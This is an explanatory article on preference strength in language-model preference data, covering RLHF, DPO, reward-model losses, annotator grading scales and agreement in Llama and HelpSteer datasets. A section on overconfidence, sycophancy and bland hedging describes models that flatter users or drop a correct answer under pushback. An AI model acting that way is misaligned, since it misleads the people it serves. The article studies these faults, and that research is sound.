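# Preference strength in training data and its effect on language model behaviour

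## Preference comparisons and what their strength means

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A judge, who may be a paid annotator, an ordinary user or another language model, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Thousands of these picks make up a preference dataset. Training on it makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen ones and less likely to write ones like those rejected. The choice is obvious for some pairs and nearly arbitrary for others. Preference strength is how much better the judge finds one response than the other.

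Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises. Response A explains that yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps. Response B explains that flour swells as it soaks up water. Almost every judge would pick A, so this is a clear comparison. It would be a close comparison if B instead gave the same correct explanation in other words and added a remark about kneading. Some judges would like the remark, others would think it padding, and a judge who picked A might prefer it only slightly. In most training data, both pairs would be recorded the same way, as a prompt with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one.

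According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the drawback of pairwise labels is that they "may hide intensity of preference". Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" response is often just the better of the two on offer, and both may be wrong. He also reproduces a comparison that ChatGPT once showed him, between two completions so similar in content that it is hard to see what anyone could have learned from his choice.

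### Where comparisons enter training

A language model starts out as a base model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, points out that a base model continues a prompt rather than answering it. Given a question, it may well produce more questions. Developers therefore collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it doesn't involve comparing responses.

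Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference comparisons. In the standard version, the SFT model writes several responses to each prompt, and people rank or compare them. Developers then train a reward model, a network that scores a response to a prompt, so that it tends to score chosen responses above rejected ones. Next, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

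Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs themselves, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, while again keeping the model close to where it started. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its overview for engineers that DPO also avoids the work of generating new responses during training, which the older reinforcement learning approach requires.

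A model trained on preference pairs learns from the contrast between the two responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed every response by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on the remaining pairs. Using SFT to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while using DPO to learn what set those responses apart from even weaker ones raised it to 59.0. If the model learns from the difference between two responses, the size of that difference may also matter.

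Preference tuning no longer dominates the training recipe as it did in 2022. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. In 2022 and 2023, developers used a single pipeline of SFT, a reward model and reinforcement learning. The open recipes of 2024 used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right. In 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became the main part of the recipe. By 2026, developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one.

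Most of these recipes still use comparisons, but in different places. The Allen Institute for AI trained *Olmo 3* (2025) with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. It used DPO mainly to improve reasoning, whereas earlier recipes had used it to match human tastes. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, a language model that judges responses, on human preference data. It used this reward model throughout the main reinforcement learning stage and again in a separate RLHF stage near the end. For the October successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company collected new preference data and trained an "alignment teacher" mostly by RLHF. The reward model for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), used only on tasks that no verifier can check, compares each response with a fixed reference and outputs the likelihood that the response wins.

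For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models, had the language model itself grade responses against written rubrics, and used only a small set of human annotations. Anthropic still has crowd workers do "preference selection", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, but the card doesn't state how much they do or how the results are used. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the leading models' comparisons are clear rather than close. This distribution of preference strength is visible mostly in research datasets.

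### Four measures of strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) defines the strength of a preference for x over y as u(x) − u(y), where u is a utility function that assigns every response a number for how good it is. A bare preference label records only the sign of this difference. Its size helps predict preferences between pairs that nobody compared. If people strongly prefer A to C but only weakly prefer A to B, they probably prefer B to C. The size is also needed to choose between an option that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre, because that choice depends on how much better good is than mediocre, which an ordering doesn't show.

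Nobody can observe u, so researchers use stand-ins. Four are common.

In a **stated rating**, the annotator reports how strong the preference is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, annotators mark the better response as significantly or only slightly better. In HelpSteer2, annotators score each response separately, and the researchers take the difference between the scores.

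**Agreement among annotators.** Several people judge the same pair, and the preference probability is the share of judgements in which one response wins. A share of 0.95 means the annotators almost all agree, while 0.55 means they are nearly evenly split. The measure is coarse when few people judge each pair. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, so the share can take only five values if nobody declares a tie.

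The **reward gap** is the score a reward model gives the chosen response minus the score it gives the rejected one. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap into a predicted preference probability. Measuring the gap takes no human time once the reward model exists, but the measure's quality is limited by what that model learned from other people's comparisons.

A developer can infer a preference from the capability gap between the writers of two responses, without judging the individual pair. Geng and colleagues used model size as a proxy for quality, with Qwen 2.5 3B writing the chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B writing the rejected one. They acknowledge that the smaller model will sometimes write the better response.

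(There are other proxies. Kaufmann and colleagues also use response time, since people tend to answer faster when the preference is strong, although slow annotators and difficult tasks muddy the signal.)

These measures can give different results for the same pair. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and includes a numbered list of factors to consider, while the other is 53 words long. Suppose two annotators rate the long response significantly better and two rate the short one significantly better. Each stated preference is as strong as the scale allows, but the annotators are evenly split. A reward model that has learned to favour longer responses might score the two far apart. The capability gap depends on which models wrote the responses, and could be zero.

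Zhang and colleagues found that annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They also trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's scores. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they significantly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most of them called it a tie. Anyone using that model to find close comparisons would therefore miss many of the pairs on which annotators strongly disagree.

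Annotators are also only slightly more likely to agree on a pair when the preference is rated as strong. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the same series, by setting aside one annotator's judgement on a pair and checking whether stronger ratings from the others predicted that this annotator would side with them. Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher for the strongest-rated pairs than for the weakest (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32).

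Unlike the other senses of preference strength, the capability gap describes a dataset better than it describes any single pair in it. Part of Olmo 3's preference data pairs completions from Qwen3 32B with completions from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. On an easy prompt both models may give a good answer, so the two texts can differ only slightly even though the models differ greatly in capability. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which studied this data, describes the paired completions as similar and innocuous-looking.

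### Why judges split evenly

A preference probability near 0.5 can have three different causes, and what a model should learn depends on which one applies.

The two responses may be equally good, like the two correct accounts of yeast. In that case, the model should learn to be indifferent between them.

Judges may also disagree because they want different things. Some people asking about necklaces want a list of considerations, some want a sentence, and each of them has a firm preference. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They sorted samples of these by hand, and more than 75% of the disagreements involved things like verbosity, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. In such cases, the model might do better to ask what the user wants, or to fit the answer to the person, than to learn indifference. Before counting, the researchers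 set aside pairs where every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference, so their result is weak evidence about mild disagreements, where equal quality is a more likely explanation.

The remaining cause is careless labelling, where the annotator chooses without reading closely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends this concern to annotators who are making an effort. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and that the same person may answer differently a few months later. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the annotators with the most inconsistent ratings from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings were of single items, not comparisons, but pairwise labels are probably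 affected too. The sensible response to this kind of noise is to discard it or give it less weight.

A split vote can come from different preferences, responses of equal quality, or careless annotators. Neither one label per pair nor a vote count can distinguish these causes, since a five-to-five split looks the same whatever produced it. Asking each annotator the same question twice helps. If they repeat their answers but still disagree with one another, they probably want different things. If individual annotators change their answers, the cause is either equal quality or carelessness, and allowing ties and checking how those annotators do on clear pairs should separate the two. Even with these checks, unclear instructions can look like different preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both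 will be consistent, but their split comes from the wording of the instructions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, accounts for such cases by treating task design as a separate source of disagreement, alongside the data and the annotators. The causes also combine, as when a vague instruction makes a careful annotator erratic.

### Overconfidence, sycophancy and bland hedging

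Three faults in finished models make all this more than bookkeeping.

Overconfidence means expressing more confidence, in words or probabilities, than accuracy justifies. For example, a model is overconfident if it assigns 90% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Blank and colleagues test for one form of it, in which the model answers a factual question correctly but switches to a wrong answer after the user replies, "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake".

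Bland hedging is a vague, noncommittal or heavily qualified answer where a definite one is warranted. Asked whether antibiotics cure the common cold, a model with this fault replies that it depends on many factors and that opinions vary. (They don't cure it. Colds are viral.)

The mix of clear and close pairs in preference data might push a model towards overconfidence, flattery or evasiveness, though the explanations for each are speculative. Training that treats a weak preference as a firm one might teach a model to sound certain where people were not. If judges lean very slightly towards responses that agree with them, thousands of close pairs could add up to a tendency to flatter. A model trained to please judges who want opposite things may settle on answers that commit to nothing. It is just as easy to think of explanations that blame the clear pairs, for instance that they never show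 the model a case where it should have almost no preference.

Testing any of these is difficult because preference strength rarely varies on its own. In the bread example, the responses in the clear pair differed by a factual error, and those in the close pair by a remark about kneading. A dataset with more clear pairs of that sort also has more falsehoods among its rejected responses. If a model trained on it is more accurate, the cause may be those additional falsehoods rather than the stronger preferences.

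## How annotators record strength and what the datasets contain

A dataset records preference strength only if its annotators were asked for it. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, released in 2022, has over 160,000 pairs but records only which response the annotator preferred, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues note in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Anyone who wants to find its close comparisons has to estimate strength afterwards, for instance with an ensemble of reward models. Meta and NVIDIA have also asked their annotators how much better the preferred response is, though "slightly better" means something different in each company's data.

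### Grades and ties

For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open models, annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses to it and had to pick one. They then marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1.4 million such comparisons over 14 weekly batches. Annotators judged helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines, because a response can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, detailed instructions for building a bomb might be very helpful to the person who asked, but they are unsafe.

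Meta kept four grades for Llama 3, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls the lowest one "marginally better". The label no longer includes "unsure", so an annotator with no real preference has to report a slight one. Meta also added an editing step, in which annotators improve the chosen response themselves or prompt the model to revise it. Some prompts therefore have three ranked responses, with the edited one on top. The grade covers only the original pair, so the difference between the chosen and edited responses is ungraded and could range from a corrected typo to a rewrite.

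NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference has annotators grade the preferred response as slightly better, better or much better. The sign of the score shows which response won, so scores run from −3 to 3, excluding 0. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out ties to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and to make annotators look harder at small differences. Annotators can avoid choosing only by marking both responses as invalid, an option for pairs so bad that naming a winner is pointless. A few annotators still claimed in their written reasons that the two responses were equal. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the same scale for a dataset more than four times the size.

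Other designs, including MultiPref, allow ties. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries on a five-point scale that included "about the same", which they chose for 148 of 821 judgements (18%). The researchers had chosen pairs that differed substantially, so ordinary pairs would probably produce more ties.

Forcing annotators to choose may capture some preferences that a tie option would miss. HelpSteer2 annotators also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores they still consistently preferred one response. In the other 54.5%, however, the forced choices didn't add up to an overall preference for either response. It is unclear how much such details of the form matter in general, and Lambert describes the effects of subtle interface changes as "not well-studied".

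### How many people judge a pair, and which pairs survive

Touvron and colleagues report that for Llama 2, the person who wrote the prompt also picked the better response. Some pairs must have had further judges, since the researchers mention agreement rates, but the basic record is one person's choice and grade. Meta trained the Llama 2 reward models on pairs with all four grades, but left out safety pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. For Llama 3, it kept only pairs graded "significantly better" or "better", both for the reward model and for DPO.

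NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference. To remove outliers, it kept the three judgements closest to one another. If those three spanned more than two points, it dropped the pair, which removed 10% of the dataset. Otherwise it averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number. The result was 0 for 22% of the remaining pairs, and NVIDIA excluded these from training too, which left 7,118 pairs.

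The scale has no 0, so two annotators who pick different winners are at least two points apart, and exactly two apart only if both said "slightly better". Any larger conflict among the three judgements removes the pair. A pair that passes this filter with a split vote therefore has only slight preferences, and its average always rounds to 0, so it does not reach training. In every pair that does, the retained annotators all agree on the winner, even where the overall grade is "slightly better", though a dissenter may have been dropped earlier as an outlier. In Llama 2's data, by contrast, "slightly better" is one person's mild preference, which another annotator might well reverse.

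HelpSteer3-Preference follows nearly the same steps. It drops any pair that at least one annotator called invalid. The public release includes the zero-score pairs, but NVIDIA doesn't train its reward models on them.

Strength can also be lost when software loads the data. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which prepares HelpSteer3 pairs for DPO, uses only the sign of the overall score. It therefore marks response 1 as chosen in the same way whether the score is −3 or −1. For a score of 0, the code logs a warning and uses the same response as both chosen and rejected. These pairs contribute nothing to DPO training because the terms for the two identical responses cancel.

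### How reliable the grades are

The largest body of evidence comes from Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues set aside 1,000 examples from each batch and checked how often a reward model picked the same response as the annotator. The model trained for helpfulness agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of "negligibly better" pairs. The model trained for safety scored 94.3%, 76.3%, 65.7% and 55.3% for the same four grades. Guessing would score 50%, so both models could barely predict the annotator's choice on "negligibly better" pairs.

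Low accuracy could mean that annotators chose at random or that the reward model missed subtle differences that people can see, and the figures don't show which. They do show that the grades carry information, because a model that never saw an annotator's grade on these pairs was much more likely to match that annotator's choice when the grade was high. Touvron and colleagues add that people also agree with one another more when the two responses are more distinct.

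The researchers also sorted the same safety test pairs by content instead of by grade. Accuracy was 94.3% where the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe, 56.9% where both were safe, and 59.9% where both were unsafe. The first figure is identical to the accuracy on "significantly better" pairs, which suggests that the two groups overlap heavily. If so, most clear comparisons in the safety data are between a safe response and an unsafe one, and training on more clear pairs would also mean training on more pairs of a safe and an unsafe response.

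A more direct check is to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* brought ten participants back after three days and showed them the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first said "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better" (58.6%). The researchers therefore decided to test their models only on the "much better" pairs.

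That is a sensible precaution, but the evidence is thin. With so few repeats, a rough 95% interval for the 15-point difference runs from about −7 to 37 points, and even that assumes the judgements are independent, although they came from only ten people. The form also allowed ties, so a participant who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as inconsistent even though their opinion may hardly have changed. Perhaps more surprisingly, about a quarter of the "much better" judgements had changed three days later, even though participants were judging answers to their own questions.

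Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises large disagreements most. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for preferences they derived from HelpSteer2's separate ratings. The raw grades in HelpSteer2-Preference reach 0.489. NVIDIA's filters raise this to 0.843, and removing the zero-score pairs raises it to 0.878. These last two figures were calculated after filtering to remove disagreement, so they don't show how well annotators agreed originally.

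The filters may also help explain why strong ratings in HelpSteer3 barely predict agreement. If that test used the released judgements, the filters had already removed most of the disagreement, leaving little for strength to predict.

Annotators who agree on which response is better can still disagree on how much better it is. In a sample record that NVIDIA publishes, one annotator rates a response's code "slightly better" because it needs improvement but comes closer to the expected result. Another rates it "much better" because it gives a complete solution. The overall grade is "better", which neither of them chose.

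### What the guidelines make a grade mean

The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines rank instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of taste, and annotators may not use it if the responses differ in correctness or in how well they follow instructions. If one answer is correct and the other isn't, the grade should be "much better". Under these rules, the pair about bread dough with the false explanation is a "much better" pair, and the pair with the extra remark about kneading is a "slightly better" one.

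Defining the grades this way makes them easier to apply consistently, but it ties strength to the content of the difference between responses. A model trained on the "much better" pairs would learn about accuracy, while one trained on the "slightly better" pairs would learn about style. That difference in content alone could explain any difference between the two models.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues changed the definition for HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators rate each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the grade depends on the gap between the ratings: up to 1 point for "slightly better", 1 or 2 for "better", and at least 2 for "much better". A 1-point gap can therefore receive either of the lower grades. If a factual slip lowers one response's rating by a point, the other could now be only "slightly better", which the earlier guidelines ruled out. The newer guidelines also vary by subject.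 For code, annotators had to consider whether it worked, had enough comments and followed established coding styles.

Under both sets of guidelines, annotators who can't separate two responses should slightly prefer the shorter one. This tie-break is reasonable for a single pair, but over thousands of close comparisons it replaces what would have been random choices with a consistent preference for brevity. Annotators should also favour a response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, and one that pushes back on a false premise. A preference for a hedged answer in these datasets may therefore reflect NVIDIA's policy more than the annotator's own taste.

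*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* took the opposite approach and asked people which answer they would prefer to receive. The instructions emphasised overall preference and didn't present personalisation as desirable. In that study, "much better" means the answer suited the person who asked, and someone else might prefer the other answer just as strongly.

Annotators' written reasons give some idea of whether guidelines work. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had a language model classify 6,618 reasons from HelpSteer2-Preference. Annotators cited helpfulness in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, stylistic factors in 5.9% and sycophantic ones in 1.4%. Earlier research had found that style and sycophancy substantially influence human judgements, so the researchers took the low figures for both as a sign that their guidance had kept annotators focused on substance.

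The result is encouraging, but it covers less than it seems to. "Stylistic" here refers to tone, such as friendliness, humour or authority. Length and layout fell under other categories, and 23.6% of the reasons discussed verbosity. Most of the 1.4% for sycophancy concerned responses that matched the user's writing style, and only 0.3% concerned agreement with the user's stated views. Annotators also wrote their reasons under guidelines on which qualities of a response to prioritise. An annotator swayed by flattery might not notice it, and would have little reason to write it down.

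### The mix in each dataset

Few papers give numbers for how many pairs fall into each grade. Touvron and colleagues show the distribution only in charts, as do Wang, Zeng and colleagues, and the Llama 3 paper gives no breakdown.

| Dataset | Strongest grade | Middle grades | Weakest grade | No overall winner | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded | none |
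| Llama 2, helpfulness | at most about 33% (derived) | chart only | chart only | not an option | not given |
| Llama 2, safety | at most about 24% (derived) | chart only | chart only | not an option | not given |
| Llama 3 | not published | not published | not published | not an option | not given |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | about 17% (derived) | about 28% (derived) | 33.3% | 21.9% | 1.72 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | chart only | chart only | chart only | chart only | 1.95 |

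The Llama 2 ceilings follow from the accuracy figures. The helpfulness model scored 80.7% on pairs with the strongest grade, at least 54.7% on every other grade, and 63.2% on average. If the average covers all test pairs, at most (63.2 − 54.7)/(80.7 − 54.7), or about 33%, of them can have the strongest grade. The same calculation for safety gives 24%.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference slightly preferred response 1 in 14.8% of pairs and response 2 in 18.5%, and chose an overall winner in 78.1%. That leaves 44.8% for the two higher grades, "better" and "much better". The split between them can be calculated from the standard deviation of the scores, 1.72. Because the mean score is close to zero, the average squared score is about 1.72², or 2.96. The squared score is 1 for a slight preference, 4 for "better" and 9 for "much better", so about 28%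 of pairs are "better" and 17% are "much better". Once NVIDIA removes the pairs without a winner, slight preferences are about 43% of the pairs it trains on.

In these figures, annotators also preferred response 2 slightly more often than response 1 (41.6% of pairs against 36.5%). Slight preferences account for 3.7 points of that 5.1-point gap. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written response 2 more often, or that annotators favour the response they read last. The large share of slight preferences in the gap fits the second explanation somewhat better, since stronger models should also win more of the clear comparisons.

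The spread of preference strengths in HelpSteer3-Preference varies by subject. The standard deviation is 2.04 for general prompts, 2.06 for science and mathematics, 1.92 for code and 1.70 for languages other than English. It would be about 1 if every preference were slight, and 3 if one response were always much better. The first three subsets have peaks near "better" on both sides of 0, while the multilingual subset peaks at 0, as HelpSteer2-Preference does.

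Wang, Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three subsets and may have trained them to give firmer judgements than those at Translated, which handled the multilingual subset. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may be easier, since they come from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, and responses to easy prompts differ less in quality. Neither explanation fits every case. Scale AI also annotated HelpSteer2-Preference, where the grades peak at 0, and the code subset also uses ShareGPT prompts, but its grades peak near "better". The vendor, prompts, guidelines and models that wrote the responses all changed between datasets in different combinations, so it's hard to say which of them affected the grades.

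### How the choice of writers sets the mix

Developers control the mix of strengths largely by choosing which models write the responses. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates that on HelpSteer3 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's response beats that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 72% of comparisons. The same Qwen model beats a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 93% and a half-billion-parameter Qwen model in 98%. On HH-RLHF prompts, the figures are 75%, 90% and 99%. Developers can therefore get clear comparisons by pairing a strong model with a very weak one.

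Two samples from the same model each win half the time on average, and they tend to be close in quality because the model brings the same knowledge and habits to both. But a win rate, like any measure of the capability gap, doesn't show how strong the preference is in a particular pair. On a difficult maths problem, one sample may be right and the other wrong, so one is clearly better even though the same model wrote both.

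For Llama 2, Meta drew the two responses from different variants of its model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to make the responses more diverse. Touvron and colleagues report that the share of "negligibly better" pairs rose sharply over the batches while the share of "significantly better" pairs fell, because the variants improved and annotators were increasingly choosing between two good responses. This happened even though Meta had annotators write harder prompts over time. The clear pairs therefore come disproportionately from early, weaker models and the close pairs from later ones, so comparing the two groups would also mean comparing old responses with new ones.

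For Llama 3, Meta again used two different models per prompt, sometimes models that were good at different things, such as one specialised in code. It also made prompts more complex as the models improved. HelpSteer3-Preference uses a wider range of models, 17 in all, including one with 2 billion parameters and one with 340 billion. That difference in size alone probably makes one response much better than the other in many of its pairs.

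### Labels written by AI

When a language model does the judging, a developer can afford to score many responses to each prompt and then choose which ones to pair. UltraFeedback (2023) has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and GPT-4 rated every response on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. A later project turned these ratings into pairs by taking the response with the highest average as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. Rejecting the second-best response instead would have produced closer pairs, and rejecting the worst would have produced clearer ones. The developer can therefore choose the mix of preference strengths, which no longer depends on which pairs annotators happened to see. Recipes like Olmo 3's skip the judging and infer the winner from the size of the model that wrote each response.

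*TaP* (2025) compared preference labels from language models with human labels on 300 randomly chosen pairs. People agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and the paper concludes that the models' labels "reliably reflect human preferences". That conclusion is about which response wins, and two judges could agree on every winner but disagree about which wins were narrow.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues are more sceptical of GPT-4 as an annotator. GPT-4 picks the better response in 86.0% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, well behind the best reward models trained on human data. It also tends to choose its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. In a dataset where GPT-4 wrote some of the responses and all of the labels, that bias could make one of two similarly good responses look clearly better.

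Results are worst on questions of personal taste. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave a language model the user's query, the relevant personal memories and both answers, and asked it to predict which answer the user had preferred. The model's accuracy was 59.6%, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. The test included only clear preferences, so near-ties can't explain the low scores. The automatic judges also picked the personalised answer much more often than the users did.

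People still label data, although a textbook published by Manning describes synthetic data as increasingly replacing human annotation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for this work despite having the strongest models. Some public datasets now combine both sources. In Skywork-Preference, for example, people labelled some pairs and language models labelled others, so two pairs can look equally clear for different reasons.

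## What training does with strong and weak preferences

Reward models and DPO normally learn only from which response won, so the loss (the quantity that training reduces) has the same form for a "much better" pair as for a "slightly better" one. Preference strength can still affect the result, because labels nearly all agree on clear comparisons but conflict on close ones. The size of this effect depends on the number of labels, the length of training and a setting called β.

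### From scores to probabilities

Developers usually start from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It also has uses in sports analytics, social choice and psychometrics, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), called its reward, and turns the difference between two rewards into a preference probability:

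P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward does not change it.

Solving the formula for the reward gap gives the log-odds of the preference, ln(p/(1 − p)). If 95% of judgements favour response A over response B, the log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If 55% do, they are 0.20. On this scale, the clear preference is almost fifteen times as strong as the close one.

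According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model assumes that preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), that a single number captures how good a response is, that the preference probability depends only on the difference between two such numbers, and that it doesn't matter who the annotator is. Real data often violate these assumptions. The evenly split necklace pair is an example. Its reward gap is zero, the same as for two equally good explanations of yeast.

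### The two losses

A reward model estimates r. For a pair with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, its loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The reward model's loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the annotator's choice, and training reduces the average loss over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss has no term for how strongly the annotator preferred that choice.

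In RLHF, developers then look for a language model π that earns high rewards without moving far from the starting model π₀. They maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. A small β makes moving cheap. This problem has a known solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that a model writes y in reply to x, π* is the model that maximises the objective, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

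Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this equation around to express the reward in terms of the language model: r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). The Z(x) term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is an implicit reward that needs no separate network:

r̂(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))

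It is positive for a response that training has made more likely and negative for one that training has made less likely. Putting r̂ in place of r in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

−ln σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻))

### Every pair starts with the same weight

Each training step changes the model in the direction that reduces the loss, which is the negative of the gradient. For DPO, this raises ln π(y⁺ | x) and lowers ln π(y⁻ | x), and the size of the push is proportional to β and to a weight:

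w = σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺))

The weight w is 1 minus the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice. At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same model, so every implicit reward is β ln 1 = 0 and w is exactly 0.5 for every pair, whether the comparison is clear, close or mislabelled.

As the model fits the pair, the weight falls. It is 0.05 once the implicit reward gap reaches 2.94, and 0.007 at a gap of 5. If training on other pairs has made the gap negative, the weight rises above 0.5. Reward models follow the same rule with r in place of r̂, but their weights start near one half rather than exactly at it, because an untrained reward model's scores aren't exactly equal. Rafailov and colleagues found that without the weighting, the method could make the language model degenerate.

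Two preference pairs with equal weight can have different effects, because the effect also depends on the texts in each pair. One half of the update raises the probability of whatever the two texts have in common, and the other half lowers it. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, a rejected program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one in the central operation, while one that returns the largest number but never anything below zero differs only in a detail.

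Researchers trained models on preference pairs with the same prompts and the same correct answers, changing only where the rejected answers came from. A model with 14 billion parameters solved 59.7% of held-out coding problems when the rejected programs came from its original version, and 63.3% when they came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Every rejected program failed at least one test, so all of the pairs were clear comparisons when judged by correctness. How much a model learns from a pair therefore depends on what the two texts contain, even among pairs that a judge would grade the same.

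### One label per pair

Suppose 100 judges compare A and B and all 100 labels go into the training data. For the clear pair, 95 labels favour A and 5 favour B. Training widens the gap between A and B until it reaches 2.94. At that gap, each label for A has a weight of 0.05 and each label for B has a weight of 0.95, so their opposing effects cancel (95 × 0.05 = 5 × 0.95) and the gap stops growing. For the close pair, the same balance comes at a gap of 0.20. With enough labels, training therefore recovers the strength of a preference, even though each label records only which option the judge preferred.

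Most datasets have one label per pair. Suppose a single judge would pick A 95% of the time in a clear pair and 55% of the time in a close one. When A is picked in both, the dataset records the two preferences identically. Among a thousand pairs of each kind, about 50 labels for the clear pairs and 450 for the close pairs would go against the majority view.

A model can still learn the strength of a preference from hard labels if the dataset contains many similar pairs. For example, if a thousand pairs each compare a plain answer with the same answer plus a remark, and 55% of the labels favour the plain answer, a network that treats the pairs as similar can learn a preference of about 55%. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version of this by showing that the reward model's loss equals a constant plus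 a measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Training on hard labels therefore recovers the true preference probabilities if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the data is unlimited and the network is flexible enough.

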